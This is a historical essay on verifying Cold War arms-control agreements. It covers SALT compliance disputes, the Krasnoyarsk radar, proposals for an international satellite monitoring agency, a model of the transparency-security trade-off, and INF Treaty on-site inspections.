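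Missile size caused a different problem. The Interim Agreement forbade turning launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones, but the Soviet delegation refused to define "heavy". On the last day of the talks, the Americans announced that they would count as heavy any missile significantly larger than the largest light ICBM then in service. The Soviet Union had already made clear that it did not agree, and in April 1973 it began testing the SS-19, which was considerably larger. American critics treated this as cheating. Graybeal told the senators that the missile violated only an American statement, which did not bind the Soviet Union. SALT II later included an agreed dividing line based on launch weight and throw-weight.

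### The Standing Consultative Commission at work

The Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments took such complaints, began meeting in Geneva in spring 1973. It met at least twice a year, and either side could call a special session. When American analysts saw something suspicious, a group drawn from several agencies reviewed the evidence, and the president decided whether to raise it. If he did, the American commissioner had to explain the concern without revealing how the United States had learned of it. By 1979 the Americans had raised eight questions, starting at a special session early in 1975, and the Soviet side had raised several.

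In 1973 the United States noticed unfamiliar silos under construction at a number of Soviet missile sites. They would break the ban on new launchers if they were for ICBMs. The Soviet commissioner replied that they were hardened launch-control posts, which gave American analysts a specific claim to test. The United States kept watching, discussed the silos again in 1975 and 1976, and closed the matter early in 1977 after its own intelligence had confirmed the explanation.

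The most serious Soviet complaint was about the prefabricated shelters that American crews, from 1973, put over Minuteman ICBM silos while working on them. Each shelter covered about 2,700 square feet and stayed up for between ten days and four weeks, and between four and twelve were in place at any time. The United States said that they kept out the weather, but the Soviet side called them deliberate concealment. In 1977 the Americans cut the shelters to about half their size, which did not satisfy the Soviet commissioner, and in May 1979 they stopped using them. Graybeal considered this the only legitimate Soviet concern. The real issue was that satellites could not see through the shelters, whether or not the Americans intended to hide anything.

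The clearest Soviet breach was a missed deadline. Early in 1976 the Soviet Union had to dismantle 51 old launchers to make up for new submarines, and it failed to finish 41 of them within the agreed four months. Soviet officials admitted this before the Americans raised it. They promised to finish by 1 June and agreed to start no more sea trials until then, and the State Department reported that they kept both promises. Graybeal knew of no other case in which the Soviet Union had clearly violated the commission's procedures, and he did not think it had gained any working launchers from the delay.

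Robert Buchheim, Graybeal's successor as commissioner, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that every Soviet practice the United States had questioned had either stopped or proved harmless on further evidence. He was defending his own institution while the Senate considered SALT II, so this was probably the most favourable reading of the record, but it fits the individual cases fairly well. For example, when the Americans asked in 1975 why a Soviet anti-aircraft radar seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles, the Soviet side denied testing it for missile defence, and the activity stopped soon afterwards.

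Buchheim thought privacy made these results possible. Americans were preoccupied with catching the Soviet Union cheating, he said, and Soviet officials were just as preoccupied with not being called liars and cheats around the world, though they would tolerate blunt accusations in private. The secrecy caused political trouble at home, because voters read the accusations in the newspapers and seldom learned how the commission had dealt with them.

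### The counting rules in SALT II

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II on 18 June 1979. The Senate never approved it, but both governments said for several years that they would respect its limits. The treaty limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, a total due to fall to 2,250. No more than 820 of these could be launchers for ICBMs with MIRVs.

To apply the lower limit, the negotiators needed a way to tell which missiles had MIRVs without looking inside them, so they used flight tests. Radars on land and on ships can follow the platform that carries the warheads as it manoeuvres and releases them one at a time. Once a country had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, the treaty counted every missile of that type as having them. It also counted every launcher of a type built for such a missile, even those that held something else. Neither side could put more warheads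 on an existing type of ICBM than it had already tested on that type.

The rule for launchers grew out of a problem at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, two missile fields in Ukraine with about 180 silos between them. The Soviet Union said that about 60 of the silos held older missiles without MIRVs and the rest held SS-19s, which had MIRVs. The Americans could not reliably tell the two groups apart in satellite images, so they insisted on counting all the silos as launchers for missiles with MIRVs. The Soviet Union eventually agreed, and missiles without MIRVs therefore took up about 60, or 7 per cent, of the 820 launchers it was allowed in that category.

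A counting rule like this removes the incentive to lie about what is in a silo, even though it does not reveal the contents, because the silo counts the same under the treaty whatever it holds. However, the rule may count warheads that an honest party does not have. For bombers, the treaty offered a way to avoid this overcounting. If an aircraft had visible differences related to its function, such as an external fitting for cruise missiles, the other side could count it separately from similar aircraft without them. Dewey (1987) warned in *The Verification Issue*, a critical study for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, that such features could also mislead.

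SALT II also came with an agreed data base. The two sides signed a list of how many weapons each had in ten categories, such as fixed ICBM launchers and SLBM launchers with MIRVs, and promised to update it at each regular session of the commission. The Soviet total of launchers and bombers was 2,504. The list did not include the weapons' locations, so an analyst could not use it to check a particular site. But it replaced two competing estimates with one figure that both governments accepted.

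The two sides still argued about what the agreed figure should include. By 1985 the United States was accusing the Soviet Union of exceeding its figure of 2,504. The Soviet commissioner answered that his country had converted some old bombers, known in the West as Bisons, into refuelling tankers. American intelligence accepted this for a few of them but thought the others were still bombers. The dispute involved at most about 30 aircraft, roughly 1 per cent of the total. The CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985), which prepared the American position for the commission's autumn session, shows why the dispute dragged on. The parties had never put into force any rules for converting bombers. The State Department wanted to negotiate some, but the Defense Department objected that this would reward a violation.

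### Telemetry in code

Verifying the SALT II limits on throw-weight and on new types of missile depended on intercepting telemetry. The Soviet Union had begun encrypting some of its telemetry in the mid-1970s. SIPRI attributes this partly to Soviet spies, who had discovered how much American satellites could intercept.

The negotiators agreed on a compromise that let each side transmit telemetry however it liked, including in code, but barred both from deliberately denying the other telemetric information "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty". The wording also covered other ways of withholding the data, such as recording it on tape aboard the missile. But it did not list the measurements that verification required or designate anyone to decide when encryption impeded verification.

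A definition would have been difficult to write because the same data serve both verification and espionage. Measurements that reveal a missile's throw-weight, which SALT II limited, also help to estimate its accuracy, which the treaty did not limit. The Soviets held that a country should have to reveal only what the treaty covered. Within the American government, the CIA wanted a complete ban on encryption, but parts of the armed forces wanted to keep the option of encrypting data from their own tests, and the United States never formally proposed a complete ban.

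Graybeal defended the treaty's vague wording in 1979. He argued that naming the channels each side had to leave open would reveal what the United States could intercept and what it needed, and that a general rule would leave the United States freer to object to later Soviet actions. The second argument did not hold up well. When the United States complained about heavier encryption in the 1980s, Soviet officials asked which channels it needed. The United States would not say, so it could not take the complaint any further.

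By 1985 the American commissioner was asking the Soviet Union to return to its practices of June 1979. This was a sensible way to make the demand without naming a channel, but it had not worked. American newspapers reported that some Soviet tests of a new missile, the SS-25, were completely encrypted, which is hard to reconcile with any reading of the clause. The United States suspected that the missile itself was illegal, because SALT II allowed each side only one new type of ICBM and the Soviet Union was already testing another. Krass found deliberate cheating an odd explanation for the encryption, since a government hiding an illegal missile would hardly draw attention to it with a second, more obvious violation. He thought a complete ban on encryption was the most promising solution, and START I later imposed one, along with an exchange of the recorded tapes.

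### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty restricted large radars because they take years to build, and a country that already had them in the right places could add interceptor missiles fairly quickly to build a nationwide defence. Article VI therefore allowed new radars for early warning of a missile attack only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, where they were badly placed to guide a defence of the interior. The treaty made an exception for radars that tracked objects in space or served as national technical means of verification.

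In July 1983 American intelligence identified a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. According to Dewey, it stood about 465 miles from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and faced across some 2,250 miles of Soviet territory. Dewey wrote that it had gone unnoticed for about 18 months because American intelligence did not know to look there. The satellites could photograph almost anywhere, but analysts concentrated on places where they expected to find something.

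The Soviet Union said that the radar was for tracking objects in space. In January 1984 President Reagan included it in a list of suspected violations sent to Congress, and in February 1985 a second report called it a violation outright. According to the 1985 paper for the American commissioner, Soviet officials argued that nobody could judge the radar before it was switched on, and called stopping or dismantling it "out of the question". The Americans dismissed the space-tracking explanation as implausible. The commissioner's instructions for the autumn were to demand dismantlement, avoid detailed technical discussion, and drop the subject for the session if the Soviet side offered nothing new.

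Their reluctance to discuss technicalities was understandable, because the photographs already showed the radar's location and direction. The argument was about its purpose, which photographs could not settle. Two years of further discussion changed little. In September 1987 the Soviet government allowed a group of American congressmen to visit the site, and the following month it suspended construction. In 1988 the United States said it would not conclude a new strategic arms treaty while the radar stood. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed unconditionally in September 1989 to dismantle it. On 23 October he told the Soviet parliament that the radar, which he compared in size to an Egyptian pyramid, had violated the ABM Treaty.

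More than six years had passed since the Americans found the radar. It had not gone into operation, so the Soviet Union gained no military advantage from it, but neither the satellites nor the commission had led to a prompt remedy.

### Detection without a response

Dewey concluded from such cases that the risk of discovery did not deter violations. In Dewey's view, the Soviet Union had been caught violating the treaties and had faced almost no consequences. Western trade and credit had continued, and renewed talks had even helped to delay new American weapons. Other critics argued that Soviet leaders deliberately kept their violations just ambiguous enough for Washington to explain away, because no American government wanted to discover a major one.

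Perry had described the practical difficulties ten years earlier, without assuming a Soviet plan: ambiguous evidence slows decisions in a democracy, starting a large weapons programme is expensive, and a government that publishes its evidence may expose the source. Satellites were therefore only part of the deterrent, because the Soviet Union also had to believe that the United States would recognise what they showed and act on it.

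Krass replied that the critics were confusing open disputes with secret preparations for war. The violations they listed were mostly activities that the Soviet Union had made little effort to hide. To gain a decisive advantage, it would have had to hide something enormous. He considered a scenario popular with American strategists, in which the Soviet Union hides 500 ICBMs in ordinary-looking buildings for a surprise attack. Soviet crews would have to secretly assemble missiles 25 to 30 metres long, fit the warheads and connect them to a command system, and a single discovery at any stage could expose the plan. His argument was close to Harold Brown's "double bind", and he thought it should stand until someone found a plausible exception.

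This is a good answer to the fear of a sudden military defeat, but it is less convincing on smaller violations. The best evidence against the critics on those is the commission's record in the 1970s, when complaints changed behaviour on both sides. The verification arrangements were much the same in the 1980s, but the results were worse. Relations had deteriorated and SALT II had never come into force. Krass reported that the Reagan administration was reluctant even to accept the commission as legitimate, while the Soviet government would not consider dismantling the radar.

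After detecting a violation, the United States could also do more than try to persuade the Soviet Union to correct it. In May 1986 Reagan announced that the country would no longer be bound by the SALT limits, citing Soviet violations, and it exceeded them that November. This removed the limits for both sides and did nothing about the radar. Its later refusal to conclude a strategic arms treaty put more direct pressure on the Soviet Union because Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader since 1985, wanted one. How much that pressure achieved is uncertain, because by 1989 Gorbachev had already agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and to admit American inspectors to Soviet bases, and giving up the radar was a small concession by comparison.

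## The 1978 proposal for an international satellite agency, and why both superpowers declined

Only the United States and the Soviet Union had satellites that could check the SALT agreements, and both kept the pictures secret, so other governments and the American public had to take the results on trust. NASA proposed an open verification satellite in 1969 and France proposed an international satellite agency in 1978, but the superpowers adopted neither proposal.

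### NASA's open satellite

In May 1969 Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, sent a top-secret paper to the secretaries of state and defence, the director of the CIA and the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. According to The Space Review's *The National Aeronautics and Space and Arms Control Administration (NASACA)?*, NASA feared that using secret satellites to verify a treaty would expose them. Paine proposed an extra satellite that the American and Soviet governments would both acknowledge and that would only verify the treaty. NASA would operate it, and the arms control agency would interpret its pictures. The pictures would be sharp enough for the public to judge, but not so sharp that they revealed what the secret satellites could do. If a secret satellite found a violation, the United States could base its complaint on the open satellite's pictures.

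That August, the NRO's deputy director, F. Robert Naka (1969), circulated a staff analysis of the idea in *Background Material for ExCom Meeting of August 7*. It described three versions: one satellite that the two countries would run jointly, a pair of cooperating programmes like their weather satellites, or a separate satellite for each country. The staff expected the Soviet Union to suggest a resolution, roughly the smallest detail a picture can show, of between 2 and 10 metres.

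The NRO papers explain much of the reason for the rejection, which The Space Review calls unknown. On 14 May, the day NASA formally proposed its idea, the committee preparing the American position for SALT approved a State Department plan to rely on the existing satellites. It sent NASA's idea to another committee to examine later. Apparently nobody told NASA. In July, Defense Department officials realised with some embarrassment that the agency was still waiting for an answer, and decided that somebody should telephone to apologise.

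NRO staff saw advantages in the open satellite but thought it was too early to discuss it in detail. The State Department's plan to tell the Soviet Union that "national means" included satellites worried them much more. Most countries tolerated American satellites overhead as long as nobody mentioned them officially, and the staff feared that an admission would force neutral governments to object. They also described a "no elaboration" option, under which American negotiators would speak of national means without explaining the phrase, so the United States would have disclosed nothing if the talks failed.

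The ABM Treaty came close to this option. Its vague wording protected the secret satellites, and protecting them had been a large part of the argument for building an open satellite.

### France's plan

In a memorandum for the UN's first special session on disarmament, the French government (1978) pointed out that only two countries were collecting such pictures and that they used them to verify their own agreements. It proposed an International Satellite Monitoring Agency, open to every UN member, which would grow in three stages:

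- In the first stage, the agency would process pictures from countries that already had satellites.
- In the second, it would build ground stations to receive data directly from those satellites.
- In the third, it would have satellites of its own.

The agency would have had little power to act alone. It could monitor an existing treaty only if all the parties agreed, and it could investigate one state's complaint against another only if the accused state consented. The Security Council could also call for an investigation, but both superpowers had a veto there. France suggested funding the agency through compulsory contributions, voluntary contributions (which might include pictures), and fees from states that used it to monitor their agreements.

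In December 1978 the General Assembly voted 121 to 0, with 18 abstentions, to ask for an expert study. *Peacekeeping Satellites* (Dorn 1987), which favours the agency, notes that the United States was the only Western country to abstain. The other abstentions came from the Soviet bloc. Of the 38 governments that then sent the UN their views, only the United States and Cuba disapproved. Eight of the supporters, including Canada and Japan, already worried that the superpowers might not cooperate.

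The experts came from countries such as France, India, Sweden and Romania. Their preliminary conclusions appeared in the United Nations' *Monitoring of disarmament agreements and strengthening of international security* (1979). They thought the agency would need pictures with a resolution of about 3 to 5 metres to find large weapons and facilities, and about half a metre to describe most types of weapon. Only a few national systems could provide the sharper pictures. By this standard, the open satellite of 1969 might have found a new missile field but would have revealed little about the missiles.

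Satellites could not verify compliance with some treaties at all. The experts gave the example of the ban on placing nuclear weapons on the seabed. For other treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, satellites could verify compliance only in part.

Two years later, the experts completed their final report, the United Nations' *Study on the implications of establishing an international satellite monitoring agency* (1981). According to Dorn's *Peacekeeping Satellites for the United Nations* (1986), they found that satellite verification was technically feasible, not prohibited by international law and potentially affordable. Even a full system with four satellites would cost well under 1 per cent of the world's annual arms spending. That would still have been a large expense for the UN, whose budget was a tiny fraction of world military spending.

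In 1982 the Assembly voted by 126 to 9, with 11 abstentions, to ask how the agency might work in practice. This time the Soviet Union voted against and the United States abstained. The Secretary-General reported in October 1983 that the Assembly would have to decide on a process and a legal framework for creating the agency. By 1987, when Dorn was writing, the Assembly had not formally considered the proposal again. In *Verification Systems from Outer Space*, Hashimoto (1994) suggested reviving it with civilian as well as military satellites.

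### The superpowers' objections

The United States told the UN in 1979 that the agency was "neither feasible nor desirable". It expected members to disagree over how to make decisions and who should see the data, and it thought the cost would be prohibitive. It also argued that verification had to suit a particular agreement and that the parties to that agreement could do it best. In 1982 the Soviet Union objected that the agency's monitoring of countries would have no link to actual disarmament, and that the agency's legal status was still in doubt.

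Both governments therefore objected mainly that monitoring should belong to a specific treaty. Dorn points out that Soviet diplomats had used the same argument for years against Western proposals for "control without disarmament". The rules France proposed largely met this objection, because the parties to a treaty would decide unanimously whether and how to use the agency. The objection was stronger against monitoring crises, since that monitoring did not depend on any treaty.

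The United States also argued that interpreting the pictures could require information from many other sources, an objection that was harder to answer. Photographs alone, for example, could not settle the later dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar. The superpowers would have had to share other intelligence with the agency or let it reach conclusions with less evidence than they had. In the first stage, they would also have chosen which pictures to hand over. France wanted the agency to have its own processing centre from the start, to give it some independence, but the centre could have analysed only the pictures the superpowers supplied.

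Under a Swedish plan from the mid-1980s, a European centre would collect and process satellite pictures, but each country would interpret them for itself. Another government had argued in its reply to the UN that outside interpretation could prevent a war by mistake, because in a crisis each superpower might interpret ambiguous pictures according to its worst fears. This was a good reason to want a neutral analyst, but the superpowers would have had to trust one in a crisis, when a wrong answer was most dangerous.

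### Why neither wanted a neutral office

Fear of espionage, the most familiar explanation, accounts for much of the Soviet resistance to inspectors but less of the opposition to the French plan. In 1955 Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, under which the two countries would photograph each other from aircraft, and Khrushchev called it a "bald espionage plot". By 1978, however, American satellites were already photographing the Soviet Union, and the agency would not have sent anyone onto Soviet territory. The new risk was that other countries would obtain the satellite pictures.

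Both governments also wanted control over how violations were judged. The Soviet Union had insisted on a veto over punishment under the Baruch Plan and over decisions by the three-man council for the test ban. The American complaint in 1979 about decision-making suggests a similar concern. A public finding by a UN agency could also have made disputes harder to settle. Through the Standing Consultative Commission, the United States could shrink its silo shelters and the Soviet Union could stop a suspicious radar activity without anyone declaring a violation. However, France mainly wanted the agency to supply information, and its memorandum did not clearly give the agency power to declare violations.

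The best documentary evidence concerns intelligence sources. In 1969 NRO staff warned that once the United States admitted having satellites, the path to "total revelation" would be "very short and swift". They had an interest in keeping their programme secret, but the risk was real. Carter acknowledged the satellites a few months after France made its proposal, but the pictures stayed secret. History News Network's *Declassifying the "Fact of" Satellite Reconnaissance* attributes the acknowledgement to the need to convince the public that the United States could monitor Soviet compliance.

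Secrecy is a good explanation for why the superpowers rejected the first two stages of the French plan, which depended on American and Soviet pictures or signals. It explains less about why they rejected the third stage, in which the agency would have had its own satellites. Paine had already shown how a separate satellite could help protect the secret ones.

Other governments suspected that the superpowers simply wanted to keep an advantage. Inga Thorsson, a Swedish disarmament official, said in 1982 that smaller nations could not allow them a monopoly on such satellites. The advantage was considerable, since Soviet satellites also monitored wars and crises around the world, according to SIPRI. In 1986 the UN agreed on principles for sharing satellite data with the countries photographed, but these covered only natural resources, land use and the environment, a limit the American delegate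 pointed out. The superpowers' willingness to share civilian data but not military pictures fits the suspicion, though a wish to protect intelligence sources would also explain it.

The explanation that best fits the episode is that neither superpower needed the agency. Each could already monitor the other well enough to detect the violations it cared about in the agreements they had signed, and they did not need the same methods to do this. NRO staff believed that the United States depended far more on satellites than the Soviet Union did, because the Soviet Union had other ways of learning about American forces. A neutral agency would have given both of them pictures they already had, and given other governments a say in interpreting them.

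A lack of need would normally have made the Soviet Union indifferent, but it voted no in 1982, probably because of its other motives. Those motives were not fixed, since in 1985 the Soviet Union itself proposed a World Space Organization that would monitor a ban on weapons in space. The United States objected to creating a new institution.

### Transparency against security

These motives are specific to the Cold War. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers a more general explanation for why governments refuse to be monitored. An inspector who checks a base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. An agreement therefore needs monitoring that reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement.

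Coe and Vaynman model a state that might arm in secret and a rival that watches it. The first state will resist the temptation to cheat if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and k is what the effort costs. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapon than if it were caught and punished. S is the total benefit of the agreement, most of which the rival can offer as a reward for compliance and withdraw after cheating. τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an effort that has not yet succeeded, and δ slightly reduces the value of future gains.

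Suppose, with invented numbers, that S is 10, G is 50, k is 1, λ is 0.1 and δ is close enough to 1 to ignore. The inequality becomes 1 + 9τ ≥ 4, so the rival needs at least a one-in-three chance of detecting the effort in each period. Monitoring has to be closer when a secret weapon would matter more. If G rises to 65, the rival needs at least an even chance of detection in each period.

A second condition sets an upper limit on monitoring. As monitoring reveals more about the inspected state's defences, war or an arms race becomes more attractive to its rival, until no division of the benefits can satisfy both sides. An agreement is possible only if less monitoring than this is enough to deter cheating. Otherwise, any inspection thorough enough to deter cheating would also make the inspected state unsafe.

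If inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, there would be no upper limit on how much inspection the sides could accept. Coe and Vaynman show that an agreement would then always be possible, even if one side could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, the slower side would learn of cheating at once and be no worse off than without an agreement. Both sides would save the cost of an arms race for as long as the agreement lasted.

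How severe the problem is depends on the weapon and on what else is nearby. Plants that make nuclear explosive material are large, slow and few. Turning that material into a bomb is a smaller activity that a state can disguise as conventional explosives testing at a military base. Inspectors would therefore have to visit many more bases to verify a ban on assembling bombs than a ban on making the material.

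### Evidence for the trade-off, and its limits

The Washington and London naval treaties, signed between the world wars, needed no inspectors to limit large warships because battleships took years to build in shipyards that spies and journalists could watch. The great powers failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces, since civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers and trained men could quickly become soldiers. Inspectors could have checked such limits, as they had in Germany after 1918, but the British Admiralty feared they would discover how low its own stocks had fallen. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

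Iraq is the most striking case, because it kept inspectors out of sensitive places even after it had suspended its banned weapons programmes. The disputed sites included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the facilities of a security office that both hid weapons work and protected him. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In recordings of his meetings, officials discuss whether inspections threatened the regime. American leaders mostly took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

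As early as 1951, CIA analysts wrote that more thorough inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but put more American secrets at risk. A Soviet disarmament proposal in 1959 raised the same trade-off. A proposed freeze on missiles and bombers failed in 1964, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success of SALT I largely to better satellites. They also find that in the 1980s American officials had second thoughts about the unrestricted inspections they had proposed to the Soviet Union.

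There is convincing evidence that governments worried about this trade-off, but weaker evidence that it was usually the decisive obstacle. Coe and Vaynman report that the arms races they studied account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, not how many agreements the trade-off prevented. Because Soviet records are thin, Coe and Vaynman had to infer some Soviet motives from public statements.

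The model also assumes an agreement can leave both sides better off. Some officials did not believe this. In 1963, the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought a complete test ban would end the United States' superiority. Coe and Vaynman reply that even those who want superiority should prefer to get it cheaply. This is reasonable in theory, but an opponent has little reason to sign away its chance of catching up. Their claim that full inspections would have prevented the 2003 Iraq War is also uncertain, because it assumes the United States would have left Saddam Hussein in power once it was sure he had disarmed.

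Vaynman has since given more attention to domestic politics. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026) summarizes her new book on how uncertainty after a change of leadership or during social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible.

In principle, a third party could remove the trade-off by inspecting everything and reporting only whether the state had complied. Coe and Vaynman think this works only if both sides trust the inspectors to be impartial and to keep their findings from the rival's spies. The CIA's use of UN inspection teams in Iraq is a strong reason for doubt. The French agency's satellites would have revealed little that the superpowers did not already know about each other, so there was no trade-off for it to remove.

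### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The superpowers did support international inspection of other countries. The IAEA grew out of Eisenhower's December 1953 proposal for an agency to spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Its tasks were to help its members use nuclear technology and to check that they did not use that help to make weapons.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty turned this into a wider bargain. Countries that renounced nuclear weapons accepted IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognised their right to nuclear energy and promised them access to equipment, materials and scientific information. Suppliers could export nuclear material and specialised equipment to these countries only under safeguards, so a country that wanted a foreign reactor had a practical reason to admit inspectors. The nuclear powers promised to negotiate in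 good faith on disarmament, but the treaty did not require them to open their weapons sites.

The inspectors mostly check accounts of nuclear material. A government declares how much it has and where, and each plant's operators record what enters and leaves. Inspectors compare the records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to check that nobody has moved material between visits.

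Washington and Moscow both wanted to keep the number of nuclear powers small, and each had reason to worry about the other's allies. West Germany, for example, would probably have found Soviet inspectors much harder to accept than an international staff. The trade-off was also milder than in arms control between the superpowers, because a civilian reactor usually has fewer military secrets around it than a missile base. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran followed the same pattern. Coe and Vaynman point out that it provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a weapon.

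Inspectors who concentrate on declared civilian plants can miss what happens elsewhere. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted IAEA inspections, yet it came close to building a bomb before the 1991 Gulf War. Neither the IAEA nor American intelligence knew how far the programme had progressed.

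## The INF Treaty: inspectors exchanged between two states

In July 1988 American inspectors entered Soviet missile bases for the first time, and Soviet inspectors began visiting American ones. Each group worked for its own government. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev had signed the previous December, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and gave the two countries three years to destroy the ones they owned. It did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft, an exception that became important when the treaty broke down thirty years later.

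### Why satellites were not enough

NATO most wanted to remove the SS-20, a missile that carried three warheads about 5,000 kilometres and travelled on a heavy vehicle. The Federation of American Scientists notes that its crews could hide it and move it quickly. The vehicle could drive into a forest or a shed, unlike the silos and submarine tubes that the SALT agreements counted.

A total ban made verification by satellite easier in one respect, because analysts did not have to count missiles. One clear photograph of an SS-20 after the deadline would prove a violation. But the ban also covered missiles in storage, which satellites could not see. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* gives the number of missiles the Soviet Union declared in November 1987 as 1,836. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* lists 979 of these as in storage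 or otherwise not deployed. Satellites could show a regiment leaving its base, but not whether all its missiles had been sent for scrapping or whether a factory was building replacements.

### Moscow accepts inspectors and Washington has second thoughts

When Gorbachev took office in March 1985, Soviet leaders had been resisting foreign inspectors for about forty years. This first changed in September 1986, when the Soviet Union signed the Stockholm Document, an agreement among 35 states on large military exercises. It allowed four-person teams to inspect an exercise, and the host could not refuse. Only five such inspections took place in 1987, but the Soviet government had accepted the principle of foreign inspection. When Gorbachev met Reagan in Reykjavik in October 1986, he agreed in principle to intrusive inspection of missiles as well. By July 1987 his negotiators had accepted an exchange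 of data, observers at the destruction of missiles, and inspections of stocks and bases.

Gorbachev had a practical reason to give way. Since late 1983 the United States had been placing missiles in Western Europe that could quickly reach important Soviet targets, and it insisted that any treaty removing them had to be verifiable. The Senate was also unlikely to approve a ban on mobile missiles if satellites were the only means of verification.

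The American negotiators had asked for much more than they got. Early in 1987 they were demanding inspection "anywhere, anytime", including at places that neither side had declared. The demand posed no risk to the United States as long as the Soviet Union was certain to refuse. Once Soviet negotiators showed that they might accept, and would expect the same rights in return, American intelligence agencies, armed services and defence companies had to consider Soviet officers entering any of their buildings. The Reagan administration had the second thoughts that Coe and Vaynman describe, and dropped the demand in August 1987.

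A complete ban, which Gorbachev had accepted in July, was easier to verify than a limit, but it did nothing to reveal a secret warehouse. The final treaty allowed inspectors to visit only places on an agreed list, so each side still had to find undeclared sites with its own intelligence.

### Five kinds of inspection

In January 1988, Reagan ordered the creation of the On-Site Inspection Agency within the Defense Department. Before its first teams left, he advised them to "trust everybody, but always cut the cards". *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, Harahan's official history of the agency, reports that planners expected it to need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year. The agency had to receive Soviet inspectors as well as send American ones, so in the spring it rehearsed at all 31 American sites, with its own staff playing the Soviet inspectors and speaking Russian.

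The treaty text, which the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Between The United States Of America And The Union Of Soviet Socialist Republics* reproduces with its protocols, provides for five main kinds of inspection:

| Inspection | Purpose | Notice | Largest team | How many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Check the opening declarations, between 30 and 90 days after the treaty took effect | 16 hours before landing; team names the site 4 to 48 hours after landing | 10 | One round of the listed sites, except missile factories |
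| Elimination | Watch the owner destroy missiles, launchers and equipment | 72 hours | 20 | No yearly quota |
| Closeout | Confirm that a base or depot has ended all banned activity | 16 hours before landing; team names the site 4 to 24 hours after landing | 10 | No yearly quota; within 60 days of the site's closure |
| Short-notice | Count the items at a declared site, or check that a closed site has stayed closed | 16 hours before landing; team names the site 4 to 24 hours after landing | 10 | 20 a year for three years, then 15 for five years, then 10 for five years |
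| Portal monitoring | Check what leaves one missile plant | None, since inspectors live there | 30 | One plant in each country, for up to 13 years |

The notice periods gave the host time to receive a team but very little time to hide anything. Before a short-notice inspection, the visiting side announced its inspectors' names and the city where they would land. The team leader named the site at least four hours after the scheduled landing. The host then had one hour to stop all treaty-limited items from leaving the site and nine hours to bring the team there. The host might have known for 20 hours or more that an inspection was coming, but the Soviet Union had about 130 listed sites and could not clear them all.

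The inspectors normally had 24 hours at the site. They could post people at the gates and look inside any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned item. Only the hosts could take photographs. They used the inspectors' instant camera to photograph what the inspectors pointed out, and each side kept a print. At the end, the team leader and an escort signed a report that could contain only facts, leaving the governments to judge compliance.

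Inspectors could bring tape measures, scales and radiation detectors, and the two sides had to agree on how each instrument would work. Escorts examined the equipment at the airport to make sure it could not do anything else. The inspectors then stored it in a room that opened only when both sides were present.

Each side had to give 30 days' notice before destroying a missile. Inspectors checked the missile's type and watched crews burn it, blow it up, crush it or cut it apart. The treaty also let each side destroy up to 100 missiles by launching them in the first six months, and the Soviet Union destroyed 72 this way.

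By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) reports that American teams had carried out 452 inspections, excluding portal monitoring, and that the agency had escorted 270 foreign teams. The entries in its table add up to slightly more, 459 inspections and 275 teams. The document and the table both date from June 1994, although the document's heading is marked as current in May 1996.

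The table lists 105 short-notice inspections by each side. The treaty allowed that number in its first six years (20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for three), so both governments used their full allowance. They evidently still thought the visits were worth making after the last missile was gone and the Soviet Union had ceased to exist.

### A working day at Votkinsk and Magna

Portal monitoring means stationing inspectors at a factory gate to check what leaves. The American inspectors lived outside the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, which had assembled the SS-20. The city, about 1,000 kilometres north-east of Moscow, had been closed to foreigners. The inspectors' compound covered about two and a half acres in front of the plant's main exit.

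In the first weeks a shift consisted of a duty officer and three inspectors. They watched the road and the railway line, and walked the plant's 4.7-kilometre perimeter in pairs. Later they had traffic lights, gates, cameras and infrared sensors that measured the outline of passing vehicles. Inspectors could not enter the plant.

The Soviet hosts had to say in advance if a shipment was big and heavy enough to contain an SS-20 or its longest stage. Inspectors could weigh and measure any vehicle. If a vehicle was large enough but the hosts said it contained no missile, they could look inside. If it did carry a missile, they could measure the canister and produce an image of the contents, and eight times a year they could have the canister opened. The treaty also limited heavy traffic to one road and one railway line, no more than 50 metres apart, so that a small team could watch both.

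Up to 23 of the 30 Americans worked for a contractor, the Hughes Technical Services Company. They included engineers, linguists, medical staff and cooks. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who arrived in 1991, also took 12-hour shifts watching traffic. She recalled that inspectors had to ask a day ahead to leave the compound, that the hosts often refused, and that an escort always went with them. Even so, The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* reports at least half a dozen marriages between people who met at Votkinsk.

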